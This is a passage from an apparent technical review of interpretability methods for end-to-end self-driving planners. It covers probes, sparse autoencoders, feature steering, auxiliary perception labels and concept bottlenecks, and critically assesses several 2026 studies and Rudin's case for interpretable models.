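As with an auxiliary task, a successful probe shows that a hidden layer contains a property, but not that the planner uses it.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found this gap in vision-language models small enough to run on a car's hardware. They made simulated street images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained probes on every layer and compared the results with the models' answers to questions about the images. In some cases the probe could tell the images apart but the model still answered wrongly, which they call cognitive failure. They call it perceptual failure when the information is not linearly readable. These models answer questions instead of planning paths, but the distinction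 would help an engineer investigating why a planner didn't brake.

A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the layer may still contain the information. Suppose a layer holds the car's own lane as $a$ and an obstacle's lane as $b$, each $-1$ for left and $1$ for right. The obstacle is in the car's lane when $ab = 1$, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates those cases from the others. A linear probe for "obstacle in my lane" would therefore fail, although the planner's next layers could easily compute the answer from $a$ and $b$.

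### Predicting where nearby vehicles will go

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed networks that drive from a list of vehicles and road points instead of camera images. One learned by imitation, and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A third, SMART, is an existing model that predicts the motion of several vehicles at once. The first two trained on increasingly large samples of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, excluding scenes with traffic lights.

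The researchers divided the area around the car, 100 m by 100 m, into an 8×8 grid. Their probes predicted which cell a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The table shows how much higher the F1 score was with the hidden layer than with the raw input:

| Training scenes | Imitation, 1 s | Imitation, 4 s | Reinforcement, 1 s | Reinforcement, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
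| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.056 | −0.008 |
| 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 | – | – |

The imitation network's layers make the near future easier for probes to predict, but the benefit stops growing at 10,000 scenes. The total F1 score stays below 0.10, even though each cell is 12.5 m wide. The layers also help the probes less with turning vehicles than with those going straight.

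The reinforcement-learning network drives better than the imitation network. After training on 10,000 scenes, it reached its destination 99% of the time and had a vehicle collision rate of 2.3%, compared with 7.3% for the imitation network trained on 80,000. Yet a linear probe predicted other vehicles' positions four seconds ahead slightly less accurately from its hidden layer than from the raw input. Either the network drives well without representing those future positions, or it represents them in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

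The baseline is just as important for the car's own path. Probes on the imitation network predicted the car's future position with an F1 score above 0.5, but that score alone doesn't show that the network had a detailed plan, because the network receives its destination as an input. At one second ahead, probes on the hidden layer scored only 0.17 higher than probes on the raw input.

More training data also made the probes' advantage larger for vehicles that would be close to the car than for distant ones. Among the close vehicles, the advantage was about the same for those approaching and those moving away. A simpler experiment without probes suggests that the networks also use other vehicles in ways they shouldn't. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from the simulation, the networks left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier.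 The researchers suspect that the training data included few examples of a car driving alone.

### Late signals before collisions

To test whether the networks predict collisions, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's predictions in the last four seconds of episodes that ended in a collision with its average over all episodes. If a network predicts a collision, the probe should give a higher probability to the cells around the car well in advance. For the imitation network, this signal stayed weak and spread out until the last second. A car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop, so a warning one second ahead is usually too late. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data.

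The comparison can't establish that the networks crashed because they predicted too late, since it leaves out episodes in which a network anticipated a collision and avoided it. Including near misses would show whether an early signal is associated with a successful escape. The heat maps also use the network's own average as their reference instead of a probe on the raw input, even though the raw input also shows the other vehicle right beside the car in the last second.

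### Correcting a prediction inside the network

A probe's weights also indicate how to change a prediction. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}_l$ to a vehicle's hidden vector makes the probe more confident that the vehicle will be in cell $l$. Jeon and colleagues averaged these weights over the set $S$ of four prediction times and changed the vector $\mathbf{g}_o$ of vehicle $o$ to

$$\mathbf{g}'_o = \mathbf{g}_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{w}_l^{s},$$

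where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They then ran the network's remaining layers and used a second probe to read the car's planned path from a later layer.

In one experiment they moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path and checked whether the plan adapted. In the other they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table counts the cases in which the plan changed as it should:

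| Change to the prediction | Imitation | Reinforcement | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle moved into the car's path | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Wrong prediction corrected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |

Correcting a prediction repaired the plan in 20 of 34 cases. This is reasonable evidence that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, which a probe alone could not have provided. The imitation network sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

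The paper's abstract says that correcting predictions leads to safer trajectories, but no car drove the corrected paths, even in simulation. The researchers read these paths from the second probe, and the layers that compute steering and speed may respond differently. The experiment also needs a count of how often random changes alter the plan, because the paper shows only individual examples. Some of these changes left the plan unchanged, and at least one turned it into a zigzag.

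### Where the command and the path become readable

Probing every layer of a network can show where in the computation a property appears. In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026) probed ORION, a driving model built around a 32-layer language model. The language model compresses its plan into one vector of 4,096 values, the planning token, and a small planner turns that vector into a path. They applied a linear probe to the planning token after each layer to test for the navigation command, such as turning left. They also passed the token from each layer to ORION's planner, without changing the planner's weights, to see what path it would produce.

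The probe's accuracy for the command rose from 16.7% (chance level) to 97.7% after the first layer. The error for the path fell much more slowly. Half of the total reduction took 15 layers, and the error reached its minimum of 2.11 m only after the last layer.

ORION's language model never receives the command as text, so it must infer the command from the scene. The probe's 97.7% accuracy is probably too high, because its training and test data contained frames from the same routes, and it could have learned to recognise a route and recall its command. The planning token starts out identical in every scene, so the initial 16.7% is not a baseline for the raw input. A probe on the camera features would show how much the first layer contributes.

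Although the path improves slowly, the first layer already contains most of the information about it, in a form ORION's planner can't use. On a separate set of frames, the planner had an error of 8.51 m with the token from the first layer and 2.17 m with the final one. A small network trained to translate the early token into the final format reduced the error to 3.47 m, closing 79% of the gap. A larger network that could read everything in the first layer, including the image information, reduced it to 2.98 m, closing 87%.

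A layer can be necessary even if its output looks bad. In a stretch of layers near the end of the language model, the planner decodes the planning token into especially poor paths. Babu and colleagues ranked layers by how badly their output decoded, and removing only the worst one raised the final error by 27%. Removing eight other layers that barely changed the token's direction raised it by only about 5%. Later layers evidently need the intermediate result even though the planner decodes it poorly. These are all open-loop results from a single trained model.

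### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so unlike with a probe, no one has to choose what it looks for. It addresses the common problem that a single value in a hidden layer often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more properties than it has hidden values by giving each property a direction in the layer instead of its own value. Researchers call this superposition.

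A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A common version computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x},\, k)\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The features with nonzero strengths in $\mathbf{z}$ are active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, gives the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$.

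Suppose a hidden layer has two values and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$ for a stationary vehicle, $(0, 1)$ for a red light and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for a loading-bay sign. If the encoder uses the same directions and $\mathbf{x} = (0.71, 0.71)$, the strengths are 0.71, 0.71 and 1. With $k = 1$, only the loading-bay sign remains, and the reconstruction is almost perfect. But a faint vehicle and a faint red light, each with a strength of 0.71, would produce the same hidden vector. The method relies on the assumption that the explanation with fewer features is the right one, which is often sensible but can be wrong.

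The dictionary's features are unlabeled, so people usually name each one by looking at the scenes in which it is most active and deciding what those scenes have in common.

### Route intent in a single-camera planner

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses one front camera and scores 50 candidate trajectories. The planner's training uses no scene labels apart from an auxiliary depth task. A single vector of 384 values initially holds the car's past motion and route intent (straight, left or right), and four layers add information from the image. The autoencoder for the last layer has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time.

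The researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes and found four main groups. One was active in left turns, one in right turns, one when driving straight at low speed, and one when driving straight at high speed. They then predicted each scene's route intent from its most active group and were correct in 98.3% of scenes. A different grouping method placed 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

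The 98.3% accuracy is less informative than it seems, because route intent is one of the planner's inputs and a probe on the raw input would be right every time. Most scenes also involve driving straight. Always guessing "straight" would be right between 78% and 89% of the time, a range implied by the separate accuracies for straight (99.8%), left (92.9%) and right (86.4%). The split by speed has the same problem, since the planner also receives the car's past motion as an input. The grouping does show that the planner keeps these inputs well organised up to the last layer.

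To measure how much the features depend on the camera, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route intents and two past motions, one stopped and one moving steadily. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, route intent 26.1% and past motion 24.0%. Combinations of the image with the other inputs explained another 18.5%, so about two thirds of the variation did not depend on the image. The exact shares depend on the design, because switching every scene between stopped and moving creates more variation in past motion than ordinary driving would. Still, a search of this layer will probably find more features for the route and the car's speed than for visible objects.

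### Edited traffic lights and steering

Some features do respond to the camera image. Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one thing in a scene while keeping the route intent and past motion the same. They turned 193 green lights red and added stop signs and pedestrians to other scenes. In one example, changing the light to red strongly affected a small set of features and made the planner stop instead of driving on. They don't report how many of the 193 edits had this effect. Some edits went wrong, including one in which the editing model deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

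Next they tested whether the affected features influence braking. Researchers often change a network's output by adding a fixed direction to a hidden layer, which they call a control vector. Tas and Wagner (2025), in *Words in Motion*, extracted control vectors from networks that predict the motion of road users. According to Jeon and colleagues, their work combined probing with sparse autoencoders to interpret and control motion. The corrections that Jeon and colleagues made to predicted positions are also control vectors, built from a probe's weights. With an autoencoder, an engineer can increase a single feature instead:

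$$z'_i = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a typical amount of variation for that feature. The autoencoder then turns the changed features back into a hidden vector, and the planner continues from there.

If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it by hand should make the car brake harder. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. A correlation this weak is of little use for predicting what any one feature will do, although Gagvani and colleagues describe the two effects as consistently aligned. Their tests were also entirely open-loop, so nobody knows how the car would behave after several seconds of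 driving with a changed feature.

They also used the features to correct the planner's scores for its candidate trajectories. This reduced the path error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when the same correction used the original hidden vector. The planner's average error is 1.40 m, so the autoencoder improves on the hidden vector by about 1 cm.

### Names that don't match effects

Naming a feature after the scenes that activate it can mislead. Feature 137, which has the strongest reliable effect on braking, belongs to the group that is active when the car drives straight at high speed. Someone who named it after those scenes would probably call it "driving fast", but increasing it makes the car brake.

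There are other cases like this. For 270 features, Gagvani and colleagues compared the correlation between a feature and the planner's output with the effect of increasing the feature by hand. The two had the same direction for 56.7% of features for braking, but for only 40.3% for the curvature of the path, which is worse than guessing. They agreed better on how far the path moves sideways, where their strengths had a correlation of 0.686. A name based on when a feature is active is therefore only a hypothesis about what the feature does, and an engineer has to test it by changing the feature.

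### Tracing features to GTRS's scores

GTRS allows a more specific version of this test because it has a separate scoring head for each part of the benchmark score, so an engineer can measure a feature's effect on each part. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder just before these heads, so that every candidate trajectory has its own set of active features. They then used circuit analysis to look for the few internal connections responsible for a particular output.

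Their procedure first estimates every feature's influence on every head from gradients, which is fast but approximate. For the most promising features it then measures the influence directly. It replaces feature $i$ with its average value $\bar{z}_i$ and records how far the output $f_h$ of head $h$ moves:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\Big[\big|f_h(\mathbf{z}) - f_h(\mathbf{z}^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})\big|\Big].$$

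Finally it discards connections that are weak compared with the strongest one for the same head.

Several features respond to a car ahead, each to a different distance, type or colour of vehicle. Motzkus and Bernhard found that these features influence all of the heads, including the one for traffic lights. Their influence on the collision heads makes sense, and it was greater for candidates that would hit the car in front. Their influence on the traffic-light head is the reliance on correlated evidence described earlier. How much harm it does is uncertain, because the analysis used only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active. The last step also compares connections within one head, so a connection can be kept even if its absolute effect is tiny. A more direct test would measure how much the traffic-light score changes in scenes with a red light but no queue, and in scenes with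 a queue but no red light.

### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also used the analysis to improve GTRS without retraining it. They picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, along with features 59 and 71, which are closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and evaluated the paths with the benchmark's own scoring rule:

| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features off |
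|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The changed version also beats the original GTRS planner, which scored 0.524 without any autoencoder, because it drives more cautiously. Leaving the drivable area reduces the score to zero, and the original GTRS did this in roughly a quarter of these difficult scenes, so avoiding it is worth a considerable loss of progress. A developer might get a similar result by giving the drivable-area head more weight when GTRS chooses a path, which would be a useful comparison.

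The paper reports scores on the NAVSIM evaluation data but doesn't say whether the researchers chose the three features on separate recordings. If they used the same recordings, the reported gain is probably too large, because some of the 256 features will hurt the score on any particular set of scenes by chance. In a fair test, the researchers would choose the features on one set of drives, report the score on another, and compare the result with switching off random sets of three features.

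The researchers selected the features by their effect on the scores, without identifying what any of the three represents. An engineer therefore knows that switching them off helped on this benchmark, but doesn't know when it might be dangerous. For example, if feature 177 also helps the car clear a junction quickly, switching it off could leave the car in the way of crossing traffic.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

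Replacing a hidden vector with its reconstruction changes how the planner performs, even when no feature has been edited. Motzkus and Bernhard trained autoencoders of several sizes for GTRS. One with 128 features reproduced 98% of the variance in the hidden vectors, but using it lowered the EPDMS from 0.524 to 0.418. The autoencoder they chose for their analysis reproduced 99.5% and scored 0.497. Another, with 1,024 features, reproduced 99.2% and scored 0.552, higher than GTRS without an autoencoder.

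Losing a little detail can evidently affect the choice of path a great deal, sometimes for the better. The gain from the three features is 0.096 over the same autoencoder with all features on, but only 0.041 over the best unedited autoencoder.

A limited dictionary is most likely to omit rare objects. Suppose a planner represents cyclists by a direction with a strength of 1, and cyclists appear in 0.5% of scenes. Ignoring that direction adds only 0.005 to the average reconstruction loss, while ignoring an equally strong direction for a vehicle present in half of the scenes adds 0.5. Training will therefore tend to keep the vehicle direction and drop the cyclist direction, although the cyclist may matter more for safety.

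Even if the dictionary includes a rare feature, the analysis may discard it. Gagvani and colleagues excluded 125 of their 384 features from the grouping because they were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for reliable correlations. Some of these were never active, but others could represent the unusual situations that a safety engineer most wants to find.

### Looking for an objective that may not be there

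Suppose an engineer checks whether a planner represents "this path leads to a collision" and finds no such feature. The planner may not represent collisions at all, or the autoencoder may have dropped the information. The information may also be spread over many features, none of which the engineer recognizes as representing collision risk.

The size of the dictionary affects how well single features match a given quantity. Motzkus and Bernhard tested this with the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. With 256 features, the best match for each had an average correlation of 0.85. With 1,024 features and twice as many active at a time, the average fell to 0.76, because the information had spread over more features. They knew these quantities were in the layer because the planner receives them as inputs, but an engineer looking for a collision objective can't be sure the layer contains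 one.

Hidden layers can lack even simple facts about a scene. In the vision-language models that Theodoridis and colleagues examined, no layer had an explicit direction in its activations for which way an object was facing. An object's presence was easy to read from the activations when the object was close, but harder as distance increased. A car travelling fast has to detect a stationary vehicle from far away.

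Training a probe gives a clearer answer than searching through unnamed features. The engineer can simulate many candidate trajectories, label each one as colliding or not, and train a probe to predict the label from the planner's hidden vector for that candidate. If this probe clearly beats one trained on the raw input, the layer contains a usable estimate of collision risk, and changing the vector along the probe's direction will show whether the planner responds to that estimate. If it does no better than the raw-input probe, the engineer still has no collision score to monitor, and getting one from that layer would require further training.

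## Deciding between constraint and later inspection

A developer deciding whether to train a network with labels or inspect it after training first needs to know how the labels affect driving. A few studies have trained the same planner with and without labels.

### The same planner with and without perception labels

TransFuser normally learns to detect other road users and segment a top-down map while it learns to plan. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* reports that adding these auxiliary tasks raised TransFuser's EPDMS on ordinary NAVSIM recordings from 82.6 to 83.6 out of 100. TransFuser's original PDM score varies by at least this much between random seeds, so the gain could be due to chance.

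The researchers also tried ViRA, a method that constrains the encoder without labels. They run each training image through a large pretrained vision model, the alignment target, and train the planner's encoder to produce features with a similar structure. They remove the vision model after training, so the car runs the same planner as before. The table shows the EPDMS for five targets, and for a network with random weights as a control:

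| Alignment target | With perception tasks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Random weights | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| SAM3 (segmentation) | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| DA3 (depth) | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| VGGT (3D geometry) | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| DVGT (geometry, driving data) | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Without perception labels, alignment with a pretrained model added 3.8 to 6.5 points, several times what the labels added alone. When combined with alignment, the labels helped most with the weakest target, SAM3, and didn't raise the score with DINOv3. With the perception tasks included, the choice among the five targets hardly affected the score. Perception labels seem to supply information that the encoder would otherwise lack, and to become redundant when the encoder can get it elsewhere. DiffusionDrive fits this pattern, scoring 92.3 with DINOv3 and no perception tasks,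 and 91.3 to 91.9 with the tasks and any of the five targets.

The DINOv3 row is less certain than it looks. That version of TransFuser scores 90.9 for drivable-area compliance without the perception tasks and 94.4 with them. Leaving the road reduces a scene's score to zero, so an average of 89.1 without the tasks is possible only if most of the planner's other errors happened in the same scenes. The perception tasks improved drivable-area compliance by 1.7 to 3.5 points for all five pretrained targets, which is a reason to keep the tasks even where the total score doesn't rise.

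The tasks produced a map too inaccurate to rely on. The overlap between the predicted and true maps, as a percentage of their combined area, was 27% to 34% for vehicles and never exceeded 0.2% for pedestrians. An engineer could not use this map to check whether TransFuser had detected a pedestrian.

Wang and colleagues report a similar result for a version of Drive-JEPA without perception labels, which performed nearly as well as planners that use them. Those planners differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

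### Planning-only training in DriveMamba

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMamba*, trained a planner that normally learns object detection, mapping and motion prediction together with planning. They then varied the training on nuScenes:

| Training | Average path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.44 | 0.15% |
| Planning only | 0.46 | 0.20% |
| All tasks, in two stages | 0.44 | 0.23% |
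| All tasks, without losses on every decoder block | 0.47 | 0.38% |

Dropping the perception tasks from DriveMamba's training added 5 collisions per 10,000 planned positions. Training in two stages added 8, even though it used the perception labels. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for UniAD, which trained more stably when perception came first. DriveMamba's decoder refines its predictions block by block, and removing the losses on those blocks did more damage than removing the perception tasks. How a developer applies the labels evidently matters at least as much as whether they use them.

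Other results from the same planner show that perception accuracy and planning performance are only loosely related. When Su and colleagues supplied the true depth of every image region, detection accuracy rose from 34.8 to 42.3, but the collision rate fell only from 0.15% to 0.13%. Increasing the decoder from 3 to 12 blocks raised the driving score in a small closed-loop test from 51.1 to 66.5, but mapping accuracy on nuScenes fell from 50.3 to 46.6, so a developer who judged the longer decoder by its readable outputs would have rejected it.

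### Learning from actions before labels

In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) tested whether driving can teach a network the properties that engineers want to label. They trained an encoder to predict the actions of CARLA's autopilot over 50 hours of driving, then trained the network to output four affordances. Three record whether a pedestrian, a vehicle or a red light lies within 10 m in the car's lane, and the fourth is the car's angle to the lane. A simple controller drove using only those four values. For comparison, they trained the same network on the affordance labels without first training it to predict actions.

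With five hours of labelled driving, learning from actions first raised the share of completed trips in an unfamiliar town from 57% to 83% on empty streets, and from 10% to 25% in dense traffic. The car also ran fewer red lights, 8% instead of 18%. The labels were still necessary, since with only half an hour of them, the network that had learned from actions completed 25% of trips on the same empty streets.

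This is useful evidence for combining the two kinds of training. Recorded actions are easy to collect, and the encoder learned from them much of what it needed to predict the affordances. Training on the affordance labels then gave the controller four values that a person can interpret. The source of the actions also matters. In a separate comparison, affordances were mostly harder to read from encoders trained on random driving than from encoders trained on the autopilot's driving.

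### What the comparisons leave untested

Guan and colleagues argue that almost all planners have intermediate representations, so what distinguishes modern planners is whether developers train and evaluate those representations to support planning. The comparisons above test this only in part, because their labels describe the scene. None of the comparisons adds or removes a label for an objective, such as whether a candidate trajectory leads to a collision. The closest evidence is the Hydra-MDP experiment, in which separate subscores worked better than one overall score, but both versions learned from the simulated outcomes.

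The with-and-without results for TransFuser and DriveMamba are also open-loop or nearly so. Xiao and colleagues let the car's actions determine what happened next, but only in a simulator and with a layer of four values. No study here measured whether the labels helped engineers find faults faster, a common reason for wanting them.

A better experiment would train one planner three times on the same simulated paths, once with a single overall score, once with separate scores, and once with the separate scores as an auxiliary task that does not affect the planner's choice. The researchers would compare the closed-loop driving of the three versions, then give engineers the same set of failures from each version to diagnose.

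### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for building in readability. She objects to training a network nobody understands and then fitting a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the network perfectly, the network would be unnecessary. But the match is imperfect, and an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time misleads the user in the other 10% of cases, without the user knowing which those are. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

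Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow opaque models in these decisions. A weaker proposal would require developers of an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

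Her point about faithfulness holds up well in driving. Even a close autoencoder reconstruction changed how GTRS performed, and features often did not have the effects their names suggested.

Her point about accuracy is harder to apply to driving. It is strongest for data whose inputs already have meaning, such as a person's age and number of past offences, and she grants that readability is much harder to define for images. A driving network must first compute meaningful values from pixels. A concept bottleneck makes the step from concepts to path readable but leaves the step from pixels to concepts opaque. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed, since bottlenecks matched ordinary networks on X-rays and in CW-Net but not on birds.

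One of Rudin's own examples also supports later inspection. A medical network had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicates the type of equipment, much as a planner might use a loading-bay sign. She writes that a readable model, or even an explanation of the opaque one, would have revealed the problem.

### Whether networks form the concepts by themselves

Someone who prefers later inspection can reply that a capable network separates the important concepts without labels, so labeling only adds work. Xiao and colleagues found some support for this when they froze the encoder that had learned only from actions and trained linear probes to read the affordances in an unfamiliar town. The F1 score for red lights was 75 out of 100, compared with 42 for an encoder with random weights. For vehicles, it was 81, compared with 50.

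For pedestrians, though, the figures were only 47 against 26, which is too poor for monitoring. Other probes did worse. Jeon and colleagues could barely read where nearby vehicles would go, and Theodoridis and colleagues found no direction that represented which way an object was facing. The features that Motzkus and Bernhard found in GTRS don't count as unaided, since that planner learned from labelled scores. Most of these networks are small by current standards, and a much larger planner might separate more concepts. But a developer can't know in advance which concepts will appear, and rare ones are the least likely to.

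The other objection is that a fixed vocabulary omits whatever its designers didn't foresee. Rudin answers that a readable model might find the same hidden patterns as an opaque one, if the researcher makes it flexible enough. The objection is sound for a short list of concepts, as the missing concept for a free neighbouring lane showed.

The objection is weaker for labels that describe objectives. A collision label covers a mattress in the road as well as a stopped van, because the simulation only needs a record that something occupies the space. The label fails if the mattress is missing from the annotations, since the simulated car then passes through it without registering a collision.

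Later inspection can also miss factors that nobody anticipated. A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder can reveal a factor nobody expected, which a fixed list of objectives can't, but it tends to miss rare ones, so a developer can't be sure that it has found everything.

### The approaches compared

| Approach | Labels needed | Retraining needed | Unforeseen factors | Does the decision use the readable content? | Typical failure |
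|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | every concept, for many scenes | at least the concept classifier and scoring layer | blocked, or leaked through a concept's value | yes, but the value may not mean what its name says | a wrong concept controls the car |
| Separate scoring heads | a score for each candidate trajectory | yes | can change a score without being identified | yes, if the planner ranks paths by these scores | heads repeat the errors of the scoring rule |
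| Auxiliary task | each predicted property | yes, if it is to shape the layer | can reach the planner unseen | no guarantee | the display is right but the car acted for another reason |
| Linear probe | a labelled sample for each property | only the probe | missed unless somebody tests for them | unknown until someone changes the layer | finds information the planner ignores |
| Sparse autoencoder | none for training, but people must name the features | only the autoencoder | may appear as new features, though rare ones often don't | unknown until someone changes the features | misleading names and lost detail |

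### Which approach suits which purpose

For debugging an existing planner, later inspection is the better starting point, because retraining could remove the fault before anyone finds its cause. The engineer should first check that the planner had a better candidate plan available and that no safety override changed its choice. The engineer can then probe the hidden layer for the relevant object and test whether the planner responds to it. A team that expects to debug many versions should also train separate scoring heads to help narrow down each fault.

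Engineers can tolerate imperfect tools here because they can repeat a test. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

A safety driver has no time to check anything twice, so the display should contain a few concepts or scores that the planner uses. Each needs good precision and recall on its own, including for rare cases such as cyclists. It also helps to show when a separate safety system has overridden the planner, since the car's behaviour is then weak evidence of what the planner chose. Unnamed features are useless here, and an auxiliary display can give false reassurance.

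Separate scoring heads or a bottleneck are preferable for a safety case because they let the developer state which values determine the choice. That statement is worth little without evidence that the values are accurate in the places and weather where the car will drive. The safety case should therefore include closed-loop results and the tests on separated scenes and on concepts set by hand. Inspection can strengthen the case by testing whether the network depends on irrelevant cues, but failing to find such a dependence is only weak evidence that there is none.

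Rudin's stronger rule would be difficult to enforce for cars, because developers and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as equal performance, and results differ too much between driving benchmarks to settle that. Her weaker proposal is already practical, because a developer could train a version with a bottleneck on the same data and publish how much worse or better it drives.

### Inspecting the layer beneath labelled heads

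The two approaches work well together, because the labelled heads give the inspection a reference point. As before, let $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ be an auxiliary head's output for stationary vehicles and $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ the planner's braking signal. We can split $\mathbf{w}$ into a part along $\mathbf{u}$ and a remainder $\mathbf{w}_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u})(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}) + \mathbf{w}_\perp \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

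The first term comes from the labelled prediction and the second from the rest of the layer. Let $\mathbf{h} = (v, s)$ again record a stationary vehicle and a loading-bay sign, and let $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$. If $\mathbf{w} = (0.3, 0.7)$, the braking signal is $0.3v + 0.7s$, so the planner responds more to the sign than to the vehicle. An engineer who doesn't know what $s$ stands for can collect the scenes in which $\mathbf{w}_\perp \cdot \mathbf{h}$ is largest and look for what they share. A sparse autoencoder can help divide the remainder into features.

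Real planners are rarely linear, so the equivalent test is to change $\mathbf{h}$ without changing any labelled head's output and check whether the path moves. If it does, the planner is using information that the heads' outputs don't capture. This could be a second, unlabelled copy of the same vehicle information, so the engineer still needs scenes in which the vehicle and the suspected cue occur separately.

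When a planner ranks its candidates only by the labelled scores, nothing can bypass the heads. The team then inspects what each head relies on, as Motzkus and Bernhard did when they traced a car-ahead feature to the traffic-light score. The team can make a useful cue a new label in the next round of training, and use a misleading one to decide which scenes to collect.

A coarser check is to switch off a whole part of the network. *PerceptDrive* (2026) describes a planner with three internal experts, for semantics, geometry and motion. Switching off the semantic expert mainly lowered the collision scores. Without the geometric expert, the car was worse at staying on the road and in its lane, and without the motion expert, it made less progress and gave a less comfortable ride. After training, the experts evidently still had their intended roles, at least when each is tested as a whole, though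 the result doesn't show what any single value inside an expert represents.

### What companies have published

Companies' public accounts describe quite different choices. On Motional's website, Tomov describes a planner built around named concepts. He says these concepts trigger the car's braking, which is more than the tests show. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 outputs a reason before its path, but the published results don't establish that the path depends on the reason.

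*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi EV, the carmaker's driving team, describes a different approach. Its camera network learns by matching the features of several pretrained vision models, without labels for objects, lanes or depth, so the team can train it on ordinary web images as well as driving scenes. The objectives are still explicit in the reward used to train a teacher planner in simulation, which has terms for serious events, reaching the goal, and six measures of safety, compliance and comfort. During training, the teacher predicts the future value of each reward term separately. The camera-based planner then imitates the teacher, and a scoring head trained on PDM targets ranks its proposed paths.

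The method still needs labels, but as inputs to the teacher, which receives the positions of road users, the map and the state of traffic lights. The team removes the teacher before deployment, so the teacher's separate value predictions are not available in the car.

*DriveZero* matched the human drivers' PDM score of 94.8 without learning from human paths, and reached 95.3 with additional simulated data. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real images, it scored 46.6 out of 100 without further training. A planner can therefore score well on benchmarks without perception labels, but these scores don't measure how well an engineer could explain the planner's mistakes.

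Company accounts are also a limited sample. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Outsiders can't check whether the planners in those systems use the objects and lanes shown on a car's screen.
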